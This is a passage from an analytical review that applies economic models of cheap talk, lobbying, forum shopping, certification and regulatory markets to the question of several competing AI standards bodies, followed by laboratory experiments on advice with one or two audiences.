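Theories of cheap talk deal more directly with what a body can learn. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how a speaker's honesty towards one listener depends on who else is listening. A politician who wants everyone's vote cannot credibly tell either conservatives or liberals in private that he is on their side. If he speaks to both groups together, a claim that wins over one may lose him the other, which can give him a reason to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. The opposite effect is *subversion*. For example, someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if its subject is going to read it.

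Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, study the question on the continuous scale that Crawford and Sobel used. They show that a speaker who cares equally about two listeners' decisions behaves in public as if it faced one listener, with the average of the two biases.

Suppose a large developer faces two standards bodies. Body A is cautious, and the developer wants its standard to be 0.3 laxer. Body B is permissive, and the developer wants its standard to be 0.1 stricter, perhaps because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. Let *t* be the strictness that each body, on its own scale, would choose if it knew the facts. A bias of 0.25 or more rules out useful cheap talk, so A would learn nothing from the developer if it were the only body. But the average bias is (−0.3 + 0.1)/2 = −0.1, so in a public statement to both bodies the developer can credibly say "mild"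 when *t* is below 0.7 and "severe" when it is above. If the developer called a severe case "mild" to loosen A's standard, it would also loosen B's, which it already considers too lax.

A's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031, while B's stays at 0.031. But B now gets more precise information about dangerous systems and less precise information about safe ones, because alone it would have heard "mild" only when *t* was below 0.3. If the two biases were exactly equal and opposite, the developer could reveal *t* in full, however large the biases were.

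Now suppose the developer wants both bodies to be laxer, the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The average is 0.3, so neither learns anything. The first body would have learned something on its own, but the developer now has so much to gain from reassuring the second that it would say "mild" whatever the facts were.

If the developer can speak to each body in private, each learns what it would have learned alone:

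| Developer's bias towards the two bodies | Expected losses, private talks | Expected losses, public statement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 and +0.1 | 0.083 and 0.031 | 0.031 and 0.031 |
| −0.1 and −0.5 | 0.031 and 0.083 | 0.083 and 0.083 |

A general rule that lobbying must be public would therefore help in one case and do harm in the other. Between these cases, the answer depends on the exact biases. If the developer agrees entirely with one body and wants the other to be laxer by a little more than 0.25, a public statement gives the smaller combined loss. If it wants the other to be laxer by more than about 0.29, private talks give the smaller loss. Even when a public statement is better overall, the body that agrees with the developer is worse off, because it would have learned *t* exactly in private.

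Combining public and private talk can work better than using either alone. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the speaker agrees with one listener and has a bias of 0.25 towards the other. The speaker announces publicly whether *t* is above or below 0.73. If it is above, the speaker also gives the exact figure privately to the listener it agrees with. The combined loss is 0.067, compared with 0.073 for public talk alone and 0.083 for private talk alone. A developer could do something similar by publishing a short summary of its test results and briefing one body in confidence.

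The simple average applies only if the developer cares equally about both decisions. If it cares three times as much about cautious body A's decision as about permissive body B's, the weighted bias in the first example is −0.2. Each body then has an expected loss of 0.061, which is still less than A would have had alone but twice what B would have had. A company that earns most of its money in one jurisdiction is likely to weight the bodies unequally.

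A developer may also prefer to tell neither body anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Both stay if they think their chances are good enough, but if he tells them the truth, the one who won't be promoted leaves. To keep both, he might avoid any setting in which they would believe him. Similarly, a developer that is content with what two uninformed bodies are doing has no reason to seek a meeting at which they would believe what it says.

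Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, finds that mutual discipline disappears when speakers can prove what they say. A speaker may then reveal everything to each listener in private but not in public. A body that meets a developer in private can assume the worst about anything the developer leaves out. Suppose one body worries that the developer is hiding a hazard, while the other worries that it is exaggerating one to burden its rivals. Each body can act on its own suspicion in private, but they cannot reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same public silence, so the developer may be able to withhold its evidence in public. A body that relies on reproducible test results may therefore learn more from confidential submissions than from a public hearing.

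All these results concern one speaker who knows everything. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, instead divides the information among several speakers, whose pieces can be fully understood only together. In its cheap-talk model, the speakers reveal nothing to a single listener but can reveal everything to several. This is probably the purest informational argument for having more than one body. However, it requires knowledge to be divided in a particular way, and a frontier developer usually holds most of the relevant facts about its own model.

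### Bodies that hear different sides

Rival bodies may hear from different groups, with companies taking their evidence to an industry body and campaigners taking theirs to a public one. In the hazard example, suppose the odds of a hazard are even and each group independently has a 60% chance of holding proof. The body that hears only from industry does best to be strict unless it sees proof of safety, and the body that hears only from campaigners does best to be lax unless it sees proof of a hazard.

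The body that listens to industry errs only on safe systems, and the body that listens to campaigners errs only on hazardous ones. Each errs 20% of the time, and because their errors never coincide, they issue opposite standards 40% of the time. Whenever they disagree, the body that listens to industry sets the stricter standard, because it has learned to distrust silence from companies.

Pooling their evidence would stop the bodies from contradicting each other, but it would not make them more accurate. They would have proof 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the odds of a hazard would still be even, so they would have to guess and would be wrong half the time, which keeps the error rate at 20%. But if they agreed to be strict without proof of safety, every error would be needless strictness, whereas before pooling the campaigners' body was letting hazards through.

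Pooling helps more if a standard can lie between strict and lax, such as one that permits a model's release to a limited number of customers. Suppose lax is 0, strict is 1, and the loss is the squared error. When the industry's body sees no proof, the chance of a hazard is 71%, so it sets 0.71. Its expected loss overall is 0.143, and the campaigners' body has the same loss. A body with both sets of evidence sets 0.5 when it sees no proof, and its expected loss overall is 0.1. It does better because it can tell when neither side has shown proof.

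Pooling cannot recover evidence the groups never submitted. The industry sometimes hides proof of a hazard, and the campaigners sometimes hide proof of safety. If both had to disclose everything they knew, the bodies would lack proof only 16% of the time, and a pooled body would err 8% of the time. In this example, a duty to disclose therefore improves accuracy more than a merger would.

Separate bodies can share evidence without merging. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes something like this for AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models. The paper argues that sharing evaluation methods, safety standards and the evidence behind them would spare companies conflicting demands and make developers less likely to move to the country with the weakest standards.

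### Who can answer a developer's test

In the lobbying models so far, groups find evidence by luck and then decide whether to show it. In practice, a developer also chooses which tests to run. Even if it has to publish the result, it can pick a test that is likely to make its AI model look good.

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being safe, and a body will set a lax standard if it thinks that chance is at least 50%. The test most likely to win the developer a lax standard passes every safe system and three out of every seven hazardous ones. Systems then pass 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), and half of those that pass are safe, which is just enough for the body to be lax. The developer therefore gets a lax standard twice as often as the system is safe, without faking any results.

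A second developer that also wants a lax standard has no reason to add a test, but a campaign group does, because any further test of the systems that passed would push some of them below even odds. If each side can always add another test, they stop only when the body knows the truth, and the body then sets a lax standard 30% of the time.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or reduce how much groups reveal, depending on which tests are open to each group. It identifies the condition under which competing groups always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever they want. Roughly, each group must be able to add to what the others reveal and reach any more informative result by itself. A campaign group that cannot get access to an unreleased model does not meet this condition, however strongly it opposes the developer.

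Opposing lobbies can also leave gaps in what a decision-maker learns, even when each can run any test it wants. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a politician choosing between no action, weak action and strong action on climate change, after an oil lobby and an environmental group have each commissioned a report. In some equilibria, she cannot tell the mildest case from the most severe even with both reports, because neither lobby gains from revealing the difference. In Wu and Ye's laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, however, two rival persuaders together revealed more than one did alone.

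Critics can counter a developer's test result only if they can reach the standards body that saw it. If the developer takes a flattering result to one body and the campaign group takes its rebuttal to another, the rebuttal has no effect on the first body. Several bodies can avoid this problem by publishing what they receive, though they then risk the silences described above. A single body also avoids it if it gives critics enough access to run their own tests.

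### Splitting what the officials know

An official who has learned a company's secrets can agree to keep quiet about them in exchange for money or the prospect of a well-paid job. An official who knows more has more to offer. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit this kind of capture.

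Suppose an official discovers a flaw in a developer's safety case. Hiding it is worth $9 million to the developer if the rest of the case is sound, but only $3 million if there is another flaw that may stop the model anyway. An official who has seen the whole case knows whether there is another flaw, and can ask for the full $9 million if there isn't. An official who has seen only half doesn't know, so if she wants an offer that the developer will accept either way, she can ask for no more than $3 million. A government that rewards officials for reporting flaws then needs to outbid a bribe of $3 million instead of $9 million.

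The paper's result that competition between regulators improves welfare depends on the regulators proposing corrupt deals that the company would accept whatever its characteristics. An official willing to risk a refusal might still hold out for the larger sum. The regulators also need different information. If two rival bodies both receive the complete safety case, the developer has to buy off two people, which may be useful, but that is a different safeguard from giving each body only part of the information.

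This argument supports a divided structure more than a competing one. One body might examine a model's ability to help with cyberattacks while another examines biological weapons, with neither seeing the other's files. The drawback is that pooled evidence leads to better judgements, as the example of the industry's body and the campaigners' body showed. The choice between splitting and pooling evidence depends on whether founders worry more about bribery and the revolving door or about poorly informed judgements.

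### The cost of turning up

An organisation can submit the same evidence to several standards bodies, but its staff cannot attend two meetings at once. Each additional body has its own committees, drafts and consultation deadlines, which someone who understands the subject has to follow. A company with twenty specialists can easily assign one to each of four bodies, while a campaign group with two specialists can cover only two of them.

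Industry already has the advantage when there is only one venue. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the European Union, says in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that large technology companies are in control of writing the standards for the AI Act. It describes the organisations responsible as historically dominated by industry. More venues would probably increase industry's advantage.

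The campaigners' absence does the most harm when it is possible to prove danger but not safety, as is often the case in AI evaluation. In that version of the hazard example, a body errs 20% of the time with a campaign group present and 50% of the time without one. If there are two bodies and the group can afford to attend only one, lobbying at the other becomes one-sided instead of polarised, and the average error rate across the two is 35%.

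A second body can also help a weak group, which may get a hearing there after losing at the first. Groll and O'Halloran cite work by Mazza and van Winden in which groups lobby both legislators and officials, and the extra stage of lobbying sometimes reduces capture. But a second body is more useful to a weak group when it can overrule or check the first than when the two write rival standards and a developer can ignore the one that listened to the campaigners.

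The table gives the main result for each combination of groups and bodies, with the assumption it needs.

| | One body | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned groups** | A sceptical body errs 8% of the time in the hazard example. *Assumes that companies can prove safety and that each holds its evidence independently.* Where groups buy influence, not knowing each other's strength weakens them. *Assumes payments, as in Costa Lima and colleagues' model.* | Each group may tell the bodies more or less than it would tell one of them alone. Biases of −0.3 and +0.1 help the cautious body, while −0.1 and −0.5 silence the group altogether. *Assumes public cheap talk by a group that cares equally about both decisions.* |
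| **Polarised groups** | Each side shows what the other hides. The body errs 20% of the time and can tell when it has no proof. *Assumes that both sides attend and that each can prove what it finds.* | Each body errs 20% of the time, and their standards conflict 40% of the time. *Assumes that each group lobbies only its own body, and that each body knows which way its group leans.* |

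## Models of choice: when developers can pick their standards body

In the lobbying models, a developer tries to influence whichever body sets its standard. When several bodies compete, the developer may find it easier to go to the one most likely to give it the answer it wants, which is called *forum shopping*. Whether this weakens standards depends on the rule for selecting a body and on how much the party choosing knows about the bodies.

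### Capture and quality under different selection rules

Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of capturing any given standards body, so that the body serves the industry at the public's expense. Suppose also that capturing one body doesn't change the chance of capturing another. If a developer can choose between two bodies, there is a 36% chance that at least one is captured (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 20% if there is only one body. If the developer needs approval from both, it escapes scrutiny only when both are captured, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2).

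The gap widens as the number of bodies grows. With five, a developer that can choose among them has a 67% chance of finding at least one that is captured, while for a developer that needs approval from all five, the chance that all are captured is about 0.03%.

When there are two bodies, a buyer or government agency that can recognise a captured body will use one only if both are captured, which happens 4% of the time. If it can't tell and picks at random, it uses a captured body 20% of the time, the same as with one body. The second body also makes no difference if the same few companies fund and staff both, because the industry will then probably capture both or neither.

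The same reasoning applies to honest bodies that vary in skill. Suppose the quality of a standard is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. With one body, the average quality is 1/2. With two, the qualities are two random points between 0 and 1, which divide that range into three parts of equal average length, so the worse standard averages 1/3 and the better one 2/3. If whoever chooses picks the better standard with probability *q*, the expected quality is (1 + *q*)/3. Two bodies therefore give a higher expected quality than one only if *q* is more than 1/2.

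Requiring every body's approval protects against capture but increases mistaken refusals. If each of two honest bodies wrongly refuses 10% of safe systems, and their mistakes are independent, a safe system that needs both approvals will be wrongly refused 19% of the time.

### Why a developer might choose a tough certifier

A developer often needs approval to persuade somebody else, and an endorsement from a body that approves everything persuades nobody. The capture figures leave this out, because they assume that a developer with a choice always wants the most lenient body. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, built the standard model of the trade-off between easy approval and persuasive approval. A sponsor, meaning anyone with an idea or product to promote, picks a certifier. The certifier studies the idea or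 product and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version. A user who adopts the product gains *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone can see *a*, the product's known appeal compared with the alternatives. Neither the sponsor nor the users know *b*, its hidden quality, but the certifier finds it out. The sponsor can also offer a concession worth *c* to the user, such as a lower price or free use of a patent, which reduces the sponsor's profit, π(*c*). Certifiers differ in α, the weight they give to the sponsor's profit relative to the user's gain, so a high α means a friendly certifier. The certifier endorses the product if

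*a* + *b* + *c* + απ(*c*) ≥ 0.

Users know α, so they can work out the lowest *b* this certifier would accept. They adopt an endorsed product only if *a* + *c* plus the average *b* among endorsed products is at least zero.

Suppose a developer sells a diagnostic AI system to hospitals, with all amounts in thousands of dollars per hospital. The system's hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. A sale earns the developer 10 before concessions, and a concession worth *c* to the hospital costs the developer *c*²/2, because the developer offers the cheapest concessions first.

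If the certifier endorses everything with *b* above some cut-off, the average *b* among endorsed systems is halfway between the cut-off and 10. For hospitals to buy, that average has to cancel out *a* + *c*, which is negative here. The most lenient cut-off that hospitals will accept is therefore −10 − 2(*a* + *c*), and the chance of passing is 1 + (*a* + *c*)/10. The developer chooses *c* to maximize that chance multiplied by its profit, 10 − *c*²/2. The best concession satisfies

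1.5*c*² + (10 + *a*)*c* = 10,

and the best certifier has α = 1/*c*. The table shows the result for a strong system and a weak one.

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Known appeal, *a* | −1.5 | −8 |
| Concession, *c* | 1 | 2 |
| Certifier's weight on the developer's profit, α | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest hidden quality endorsed | −9 | 2 |
| Chance of endorsement | 95% | 40% |
| Developer's expected profit | 9.0 | 3.2 |

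The developer of the weak system chooses a certifier that will probably reject the system. If the developer went to the friendlier certifier with the same concession, that certifier would endorse any system with a hidden quality above −2. Endorsed systems would then have an average hidden quality of 4, too little to make up for an *a* + *c* of −6, so no hospital would buy one.

The developer combines a tougher certifier with a larger concession because toughness is an inefficient way to gain trust. Raising the cut-off by 1 raises the average quality of endorsed systems by half as much, so offsetting a loss of 1 in known appeal through toughness alone lowers the developer's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Concessions hurt the developer increasingly as they grow, so it uses some of each. Chiao and colleagues show that the same pattern holds for a wide class of distributions of hidden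 quality. If the concession is a price cut, every dollar the user gains costs the developer a dollar, and the best certifier gives both sides' interests equal weight. Weaker products then sell at lower prices, and the developer may turn to a tougher certifier only once the price has reached zero.

Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on the private choice of certifier for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when standards are attractive. They also find that a sponsor with few certifiers to choose from has to concede more than it would like. If the weak system's only available certifier were the one with α = 1, the developer would have to concede about 3.1 instead of 2 to make the endorsement credible, and its expected profit would fall from 3.2 to 2.6. Chiao and colleagues show that when there are few bodies, friendlier ones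 may therefore demand larger concessions than tough ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. They also tested the theory on real standards bodies.

A developer may also try several certifiers in turn. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find conditions under which sellers apply first to a demanding certifier that doesn't reveal its rejections, then to a less demanding one if the first turns them down. An endorsement from an easy certifier may therefore hide an earlier rejection, which is an argument for requiring AI developers to disclose every body they have applied to.

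Competition can lead developers to choose harder tests. Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, study a buyer who wants the better of two products and sees only whether each has passed a test. If both products take the same test, the best choice is a test that half of all products pass. The two results then match half the time, so the buyer has to guess and picks the worse product 25% of the time overall. If each firm chooses its own test before it knows its product's quality, the error rate falls to about 23.1%. Firms tend to choose hard tests because passing one is more impressive. Their tests are harder than is best for the buyer, and banning the hardest fifth or so reduces errors slightly, to just under 23%. A buyer who could assign the tests would give one product a test that a third of products pass and the other a test that two thirds pass, and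 would err only 16.7% of the time. In this model, letting firms choose therefore leads to fewer errors than a uniform test, provided that the buyer knows how hard each test is.

### Harm to outsiders and endorsements nobody can judge

In Lerner and Tirole's model, a lenient certifier is unattractive because users know that poor quality will harm them. But the users of a frontier model suffer little of the harm if a stranger uses it to attack a power grid.

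Suppose each sale of the strong system also does 10 of harm to outsiders, meaning people other than the developer and the hospital. The developer earns 9.5 from a sale and the hospital breaks even on average, so the average sale does more harm than good. But the harm to outsiders doesn't affect what the developer or the hospital chooses. A certifier that counted it would reject more systems, hospitals would pay nothing extra for its endorsement, and the developer would choose another certifier. A tougher certifier can attract business only if someone makes the developer take outsiders into account, for example by holding it liable for the harm or refusing to let it sell without that certifier's approval.

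The model also assumes that users know how strict each certifier is. Suppose hospitals think every endorsement means a hidden quality of at least 2. The developer of the weak system can then go to a certifier that endorses everything, which lets it sell every time instead of 40% of the time. Its expected profit rises from 3.2 to 8, while each hospital loses 6 on average. Hospitals may eventually learn to distrust all endorsements, including those of strict certifiers, but only after experiencing bad outcomes. If the bad outcome is a rare catastrophe, they may get no warning before it happens.

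Models of environmental labels give similar results. Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, describe a model by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak in which a second label always helps the environment if consumers are fully informed but harms it if they cannot tell which label is stricter. They also review a model by Harbaugh and colleagues in which uncertainty about what each label requires can undermine the value of labelling altogether.

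Few buyers of AI systems could tell whether thirty days of in-house testing is stricter than ten days of testing by outsiders. Lerner and Tirole's result fits best where a business customer would suffer directly from a failure and employs people who can understand the standard, as might be true of a bank buying a fraud detection system.

### Rival labels that respond to each other

Lerner and Tirole treat each certifier's attitude as fixed, whereas Fischer and Lyon let the bodies choose their standards strategically. In their model, a campaign group and an industry association can each offer one label. The campaign group wants the largest total environmental improvement, while the association wants the largest total profit for its industry. Buyers understand both labels perfectly and pay more for greener products, though each further improvement adds less to the price. Improvement costs some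 firms more than others, and each firm adopts whichever label is more profitable for it, or neither.

The paper's worked example assumes that costs are spread evenly across firms. Strictness is the amount of improvement a label requires. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, multiplies strictness by the share of firms that adopt each label.

| Labels available | Campaign group's label | Industry's label | Average improvement per firm |
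|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's only | Strictness 9.0, 15.6% of firms | None | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | None | Strictness 2.16, 43.2% of firms | 0.94 |
| Both | Strictness 9.0, 8.4% of firms | Strictness 1.53, 42.3% of firms | 1.40 |

When the industry association introduces its own label, the campaign group loses almost half its members. This loss exactly offsets the gain from firms that previously had no label and now adopt the industry's. The association also makes its label laxer than it would without a rival, because the firms that can improve most cheaply, which would have favoured a stricter industry label, have gone to the campaign group. The association is left with firms that have higher costs.

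The exact balance depends on costs being evenly spread across firms. In simulations with other distributions, Fischer and Lyon found that competition tended to harm the environment when firms had similar costs, because the two labels were competing for the same firms. It also did harm when most firms could improve cheaply, because a strict label alone could have attracted most of them. Competition helped when only a few firms could improve cheaply, because the campaign group could keep a strict label for them while the industry's label drew in some of the rest. Whenever the campaign group relaxed its standard in response to competition, the environment did worse than with the campaign group's label alone.

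In this model, the effect of adding a second label therefore depends on which label came first. Adding a campaign group's label to an industry label always improves the environment, but adding an industry label to a campaign group's label can do harm. Industry profits rise in both cases, so an industry's support for a second label is weak evidence that the public would benefit.

If the model carries over to AI, one strict label would work better for a handful of frontier developers with similar resources, as it does for firms with similar costs. Thousands of companies that build products on other people's models are more varied, so a strict label and a basic one might achieve more together. But the model adds up improvements across firms, so nine firms that each make one unit of improvement do as much good as one firm that makes nine. That may be reasonable for emissions, but it fits catastrophic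 risk poorly, because the least careful developer could undo the good done by all the others.

### Regulatory markets

A government can let developers choose among rival bodies that it has approved. Hadfield and Clark propose such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), first published as a preprint in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. They think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide questions such as what counts as discrimination.

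In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulators write requirements, monitor their clients and can fine them. They compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since every licensed regulator must show that it achieves the government's outcomes. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

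For example, a government worried about biological weapons would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group would start with a general principle and make its requirements more specific as it gained experience.

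The system could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for demographic bias. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels similar to juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that is licensed where it wants to sell. Countries can keep different goals without making the company follow separate procedures in each one.

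In a regulatory market, regulators compete over methods, but the government sets the aims for all of them. A race to the bottom would have to stop at the level the government enforces, and how well it can enforce that level depends on whether it can measure the outcome. It can use accident rates to compare the regulators of self-driving cars, but catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. Suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a worse regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is still a 90% chance that the first group has caused none and an 82% chance that the second hasn't either. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack.

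In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers could choose to be certified by one of several private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. The bodies would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because models change too often. They would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. Ball considers it essential to have more than one body so that different approaches can be tested against each other, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom by regulators and industry.

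Because the system is voluntary, developers can also choose no body at all, and they will if the certifiers ask for more than the legal protection is worth. This limits how strict the certifiers can be, even if the government prevents them from undercutting one another. The legal protection also removes one reason a developer might care about harm to outsiders. If a certifier is too lenient, someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a model loses the benefit of strict certification and may also be unable to sue the developer. Hadfield and Clark's mandatory system prevents developers from opting out, but it needs a legislature willing to impose it.

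### How to pay private regulators

Investing in good tests raises a private regulator's costs, and its clients may not reward it for doing so. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well, to study how a government could pay private regulators to invest in good tests. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A high-quality regulator pays an extra cost of 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality one pays nothing extra and catches none. Companies see which type of regulator they face before deciding whether to take precautions.

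A flat payment to every regulator fails because the low-quality ones receive it too and still have lower costs. Bova and colleagues compare two other designs. A *bounty* pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's earnings when the payment is 1.2.

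| What companies do | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies learn to behave under a high-quality regulator, which then has nobody to catch and loses its investment, however large the bounty. Regulators give up on quality, and the companies go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can have the same flaw if regulators earn trust mainly by exposing violations.

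The vigilant incentive works when companies respond to the quality of their regulator, because only high-quality regulators then keep the payment. The payment must exceed the extra cost of quality, which is 1 here. Even so, some regulators remain low-quality. When companies take precautions regardless of their regulator's quality, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Regulators therefore grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

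Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that catches the same share of unsafe companies. The government regulator deters all unsafe behaviour when companies would otherwise take risks that society would rather they avoided. But it also punishes companies when the risk is low and society would benefit from faster development. The market does this less, because private regulators stop investing where they cannot deter anyone. Bova and colleagues therefore favour the market when nobody knows how risky the technology is. They add that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough, which weakens the case for the market where risks are catastrophic.

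The model leaves out forum shopping, since it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that will evaluate them favourably. If a company will pay an extra 0.5 for a regulator that cannot catch it, the vigilant payment has to exceed 1.5 instead of 1. The model also assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it finds out only a quarter of the time, a low-quality regulator usually keeps its payment, and the payment has to exceed 6 to make quality worthwhile. A government that is bad at detecting violations would therefore have to pay private regulators a lot to make them any better at it.

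### Too few companies, capture and weak oversight

Hadfield and Clark discuss several objections to their own proposal, one of which is that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share, competition law and rules that make switching easier, and they expect a global market to support more regulators than a national one. These measures would help with AI in hiring or banking, but less with frontier models. If five developers of equal size shared two regulators, one regulator would have at most two clients and would lose at least half its income if one left. It would be reluctant to fail either client, and a rule that made switching easier would increase the threat of losing one.

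Private regulators may also be captured, because they sell their services to the companies they regulate and may help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark reply that government regulators can be captured too. They add that overseeing five or ten private regulators should be easier than overseeing a thousand AI companies, and that each regulator has a reason to expose rivals that win clients by cheating. But a regulator has less reason to expose the others if all of them are lenient, because it would invite scrutiny of itself. The comparison with a thousand companies also doesn't apply to frontier AI, where there may be about as many regulators as developers.

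The objection Hadfield and Clark take most seriously is that governments may fail to invest in oversight. As examples, they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and the US aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They argue that charging companies for regulation would cover part of the cost, but accept that the government would still need its own budget and technical experts. They also concede that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

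A government can also interfere too much. After a well-publicised accident, legislators might start dictating methods instead of outcomes, and companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with their private regulator. Hadfield and Clark offer no specific remedy. The danger is probably greatest where outcomes are hard to measure, because a private regulator then has little evidence to defend its methods.

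## Controlled experiments on advice and auditing

The models assume that companies, campaign groups and standards bodies reason correctly about one another's incentives. Economists have tested parts of this assumption in laboratories, where students play advisers and decision makers for money and the experimenter knows what the adviser may be hiding. A field experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

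### One adviser with one or two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons predicted that a second listener can make a speaker either more or less honest. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested this with 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to an adviser, who told a decision maker "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. The decision maker then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, where the adviser had to send the same message to two decision makers. Roles and partners changed every round.

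When advisers and decision makers shared interests, advisers told the truth 96.5% of the time. When their interests conflicted, advisers told the truth 60% of the time and decision makers believed them 69% of the time. Theory predicts that messages in the second case would be worthless, and so true only half the time. Earlier cheap-talk experiments had also found more honesty and trust than theory predicts.

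The table shows the results of three of the games with two audiences. Theory predicts that the joint message is always true in the first two and worthless in the third.

| Adviser's interests | Truthful to each alone | Truthful to both together | Joint message believed by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the two decision makers cancel out | 43% and 63% | 94% | 95% and 92% |
| Agreement with the first outweighs conflict with the second | 96% and 72% | 92% | 97% and 17% |
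| Conflict with the second outweighs agreement with the first | 97% and 72% | 80% | 22% and 69% |

The first row resembles the situation of a developer that finds one standards body too strict and another too lax. Advisers were far more honest when they spoke to both decision makers at once, and the decision makers realised this.

Decision makers did much worse in the other two games. In the second, the decision maker whose interests conflicted with the adviser's believed only 17% of messages, although 92% were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students thought about their own conflict with the adviser and overlooked the other audience. But students who had the same conflict and no other audience believed 56% of messages, so this cannot be the whole explanation. In the third game, the decision maker who shared the adviser's interests believed so few messages that he or she would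 have chosen correctly only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Mistakes became rarer with practice, especially in the hardest games. But a rule that makes developers speak publicly could make them more honest without making standards bodies better informed, if the bodies don't realize that the developers' incentives have changed.

The two decision makers in that experiment did not affect each other's earnings, but rival standards bodies compete for the same developers. Li and Peeters's *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences* studies a company that wants to understate the demand in its market to two potential competitors, each of which must decide whether to enter. The company's messages again contained more truth than theory predicts, but the competitors used the information so poorly that payoffs were no better than they could have been without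 communication.

### Two advisers with opposite biases

Krishna and Morgan's theory implies that a body should gain a great deal from hearing a second adviser with the opposite bias. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* with 553 students in Hong Kong, 320 of them in the main treatments. Advisers saw a number from 0 to 100, and a decision maker tried to match it. A lone adviser wanted a figure 10 or 20 points too high. With two advisers, one wanted a figure too high and the other a figure too low by the same amount. Each group played 30 rounds.

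The table converts the results to the 0-to-1 strictness scale used earlier. On that scale, a body with no information has an expected loss of 0.083. The cautious prediction for two advisers comes from Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, in which the body learns nothing when their reports disagree. Krishna and Morgan's more optimistic theory allows a loss of zero.

| | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
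| One adviser, best case in theory | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| One adviser, observed | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Two opposed advisers, cautious theory | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Two opposed advisers, observed | 0.009 | 0.031 |

The second adviser helped less than expected, partly because one adviser alone was much more informative than theory allows. Battaglini and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from the second adviser, but their test compared only four independent groups with four others, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. The observed loss fell by 30% at the smaller bias and 20% at the larger one.

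Decision makers also had trouble with conflicting reports. At the larger bias, the two advisers' figures were 75 points apart on average. Decision makers chose almost exactly 50 in 11% of rounds, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of them. Battaglini and colleagues call this the *confusion effect*, in which people who receive contradictory advice sometimes ignore all of it. It arose partly because many advisers simply reported 0 or 100. A decision maker who hears both extremes learns very little, so 50 is a sensible choice.

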